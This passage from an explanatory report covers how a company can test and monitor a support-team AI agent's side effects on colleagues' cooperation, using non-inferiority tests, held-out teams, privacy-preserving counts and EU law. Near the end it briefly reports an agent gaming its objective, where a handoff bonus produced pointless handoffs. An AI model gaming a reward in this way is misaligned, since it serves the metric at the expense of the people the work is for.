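$$6\sqrt{\frac{1}{6} + \frac{1}{6}} = 3.46$$

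and the 95% confidence interval is −4 ± 2.23 × 3.46, or from −11.7 to +3.7. It includes zero, so the company could truthfully report that it found no significant harm. But it also includes a fall of almost 12 points, more than twice the margin.

Even if the agent lowered the share by five points, a pilot this small would show a statistically significant fall only about one time in four. A company that accepts "no significant harm" as a pass therefore has a reason to keep its pilots small.

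A *non-inferiority test* removes that reason. The agent passes only if the whole confidence interval lies above −5, which rules out a fall as large as the margin.

| Pilot | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval | Significant harm? | Passes the non-inferiority test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 teams with the agent, 6 without | −4 | −11.7 to +3.7 | No | No |
| 20 teams with the agent, 20 without | −1 | −4.8 to +2.8 | No | Yes |

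Failing the test means only that the pilot can't rule out harm, not that the agent is harmful. The two tests can also disagree in the opposite direction, because with several hundred teams, a fall of two points could be statistically significant and still well within the margin.

Technology companies already use this method for guardrail metrics, which are measures that a new feature must not damage. Spotify's *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics* contrasts the two tests, using sales as its example. A company could apply the same statistics to the number of questions that colleagues answer.

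*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) sets out the rules Spotify uses to combine several guardrails into one decision. It shows that adding guardrails doesn't require a stricter test for each one. If the agent really lowers the share of answered questions by five points, it has at most a 2.5% chance of passing the test for that metric. It has to pass every test to be approved, so adding more tests can't raise its chance of approval.

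However, adding guardrails makes a harmless agent more likely to fail. With 20 teams in each half, an agent that has no effect on answered questions has about a 73% chance of passing that test. If the other two tests are equally demanding and the results are independent, its chance of passing all three is 0.73³, or about 39%. Raising the overall chance to 80% would require a pass rate of about 93% on each test. The department has no more teams to add, but a longer pilot would average out more of the week-to-week variation. Reducing the standard deviation from 6 points to about 4.5 would be enough.

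If the company can't run a longer pilot, it could drop a guardrail or agree with the staff beforehand on a wider margin. Either is better than a pilot that a harmless agent will probably fail, because managers will be tempted to ignore its result.

### Catching a slow drift

A ten-week trial can't show what happens after a year, so if the agent passes, the company should keep some teams on the old arrangement for comparison. Suppose it gives the agent to 32 teams and withholds it from eight, chosen at random from the teams that haven't used it. The table shows how the share of questions that colleagues answer might change over time.

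| Months after the rollout | Teams with the agent | Held-out teams | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| 6 | 67% | 69.5% | 2.5 points |
| 12 | 64% | 69% | 5 points |
| 18 | 61% | 68.5% | 7.5 points |
| 24 | 58% | 68% | 10 points |

In the teams with the agent, the share of questions answered by colleagues falls by half a percentage point a month. An alarm triggered by a three-point drop in a month would not go off at any time in the two years, even though colleagues went from answering 28 of every 40 questions to about 23.

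Comparing each month with the level before the rollout would show the fall but not its cause. Here, two of the 12 points would have been lost even without the agent, perhaps because new products made the questions harder.

Eight held-out teams are enough to detect a large gap but not a small one. Assuming the same standard deviation as before, the estimated gap has a margin of error of about 4.8 points. A check at month 12 would have only slightly more than an even chance of finding a significant difference, and one at month 18 would have about an 87% chance. Holding out 20 teams would reduce the margin of error to 3.8 points but would keep half the department from using an agent that may well be helping.

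The comparison can also become less fair over time. People move between teams and take their habits with them, and a held-out team may resent not having the agent. Rotating the held-out teams every year would share the burden, but a team that has just lost the agent may still behave as if the agent were there. One compromise is to rotate half of the held-out teams and keep the other half fixed.

The company should also schedule short periods without the agent in the other 32 teams, for example one randomly chosen day each quarter. This shows whether people can still assign cases and find help on their own, and it prepares them for an outage.

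The company should test the agent again whenever its model or objective changes. An agent that used to maximise the number of cases solved may treat people differently once it maximises cases solved per hour. The company can give the new version to 16 of the 32 teams for a month before the others get it. With so few teams, this test will detect only large changes, so the company still needs the held-out teams to detect small ones that build up. If the company rents the agent, its contract should require the supplier to announce updates in advance. Otherwise, staff may notice a change in the agent before the company knows about the update.

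### When measuring becomes surveillance

To count how many questions colleagues answer, someone has to record who asked and who replied. The same record shows who rarely helps, who asks basic questions and who talks to the union representative.

Workers have good reason to worry about such records. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a 2020 ruling by a court in Bologna that the delivery company Deliveroo's system had unlawfully cut riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even when ill or on strike. It also describes Human Rights Watch research in a dozen countries, in which drivers said they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings.

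If people will take a dangerous ride to protect a rating, they will probably also post "looking into it" under a colleague's question to protect a reply rate, which would hide a real fall in help. Others may move their conversations out of sight, as some of Team Agent's users did, and that would look like a fall even if people helped each other as much as before. Measuring the held-out teams in the same way removes these biases only if their members react to being measured as the other teams do, and people who already have an agent in their chat may be warier.

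Aggregating the data protects people best. The company needs only the average for each group of teams, so software can count the replies and delete the names before anyone sees them. Even an average for one team of five can reveal information about one person, for example if it drops in the week that person is on holiday. However, with aggregated data, nobody would notice if one person became isolated while the department's average stayed the same.

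Asking for consent works less well for messages than for interviews and questionnaires, where people describe their own experience. Employees may find it hard to refuse their employer, and every exchange involves at least two people. If 80% of staff agree, both people agree in only about 64% of pairs, and all five members agree in about a third of teams. Those who refuse may also be those whose relationships have suffered most.

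Giving workers access to the results lets them check what the company does with the data and challenge its conclusions, although it doesn't reduce how much the company collects. For this department, the best combination is probably to count replies without names, show everyone the results at the same time as managers, and use voluntary interviews to learn what the averages miss. The staff should also have a written promise that nobody will use the counts to judge individuals.

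For some companies, EU law has already settled part of this conflict in favour of privacy. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (the Platform Work Directive, 2024) covers companies that organise paid work through apps or websites. Their automated monitoring and decision systems may not process personal data about workers' private conversations, including those with each other. The companies must also give workers a way to communicate privately, and must not monitor it. A delivery platform therefore couldn't count riders' replies to each other in that channel, even to find out whether its dispatch system was damaging their relationships. It would need another method, such as an anonymous survey run by the riders' representatives.

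### What EU law requires

The Platform Work Directive also comes closest to requiring the kind of monitoring described here. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how individual decisions by their automated systems affect workers, including their working conditions and equal treatment. They must involve workers' representatives in the evaluation and give them the results, which workers can also request. Platforms must also consult the representatives about decisions likely to lead to new systems or substantial changes in their use. For employees, they must assess risks to safety and health, including psychosocial risks.

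None of this requires anyone to measure how workers treat each other. An evaluator could count isolation or conflict between colleagues as a psychosocial risk, but the directive mentions neither. Its focus on individual decisions also makes gradual changes easy to miss. Each time the agent sends a hard case to Ana instead of Ben, the effect on Ben is negligible, but hundreds of these decisions together cause harm. The directive doesn't require a comparison group either. In the example above, the gap would have reached ten points by the time a two-yearly evaluation was due.

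The directive wouldn't normally apply to the support department anyway, because an ordinary employer isn't a platform. Even for platforms, a directive generally creates duties only once a country has written it into national law. The deadline was 2 December 2026, and Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*, reported for the news site EUobserver that all but four member states missed it. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, gives further details of that count, and Simet and Bacciarelli describe some of the countries that are furthest behind:

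| Position around the deadline | Countries |
|---|---|
| Met the deadline | Estonia, Italy, Lithuania, Slovakia |
| Complied with parts of the directive | Bulgaria, Czechia, Sweden |
| Had laws giving platform workers an employment status | Cyprus, Malta |
| Was drafting a law but had said it would be late | France |
| Had not published a draft | Eight countries, including Denmark and Germany |

About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that the upper house of Germany's parliament had called on the government to present a bill before the deadline.

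The EU's AI Act also covers ordinary employers. It classes an AI system as high-risk if its purpose is to assign tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a system that uses performance ratings, reliability or response times to assign tasks is high-risk, while one that uses only availability, location or a required qualification generally isn't.

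The support agent would therefore be high-risk if it sent hard cases to Ana because she solves more of them, but not if it sent them to whoever was on shift. The Commission's reasoning in the draft, which fits Ben's situation well, is that complex or visible assignments can lead to advancement, while repetitive ones may in practice rule out promotion.

However, this reasoning concerns Ben's career, not whether his colleagues still ask him for help. A facilitator that assigned no tasks and evaluated nobody could lead a whole team to stop talking in its chat without being high-risk under these rules. But a tool that used AI to score how well each employee responds to colleagues would probably be high-risk, because the draft treats systematic monitoring of workers' behaviour as a separate high-risk use. A company checking for spillovers therefore has both legal and privacy reasons to prefer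 simple counts without names.

High-risk status brings duties such as human oversight and monitoring of the system, but these concern risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Like the directive, the Act doesn't specifically require anyone to measure effects between people. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (July 2026), an amending law, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline*.

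### What to do when a measure falls

The company should decide before the rollout what it will do if a measure falls. For example, it could agree to act whenever a half-yearly check shows a gap of more than five points in answered questions. If the agent had no effect, chance would produce such a gap in about one check in fifty.

If colleagues have stopped answering questions, the company could limit how much the agent posts. For example, the agent could wait an hour before suggesting an answer, or reply only when nobody else has. This should help if the silence comes from a "bystander effect", but none of the experiments described earlier tested such a limit.

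If too few people can handle hard cases, the company can return some assignments to the team leads. This may only slightly reduce the number of cases solved. If a team lead gives Ben 25 of the next 100 hard cases and Ana the other 75, then at their earlier success rates (80% for Ana and 76% for Ben), Ana would solve 60 and Ben 19. The team would solve 79 cases, one fewer than if Ana had taken them all, and would gain a second person who can do the work.

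The agent could also suggest assignments and leave the decision to the team. The best evidence for this comes from the driving experiments, where assistance that left decisions to drivers harmed cooperation less than assistance that replaced them. But driving a toy car is very different from assigning support cases, and a busy team may just accept every suggestion.

Another option is to change the agent's objective, but rewarding it for the number of replies between colleagues could produce pointless replies, as the handoff bonus produced pointless handoffs.

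The company should try whichever remedy it chooses on half of the 32 teams first, to see whether the measure recovers more in those teams than in the others.

Withdrawing the agent is the last resort, and it may not undo the damage. The small test of removing automatic steering showed no clear recovery. The company should therefore keep comparing the former users with the held-out teams until the gap closes. Meanwhile, the team leads may need to give Ben extra hard cases to make up for the practice he missed.
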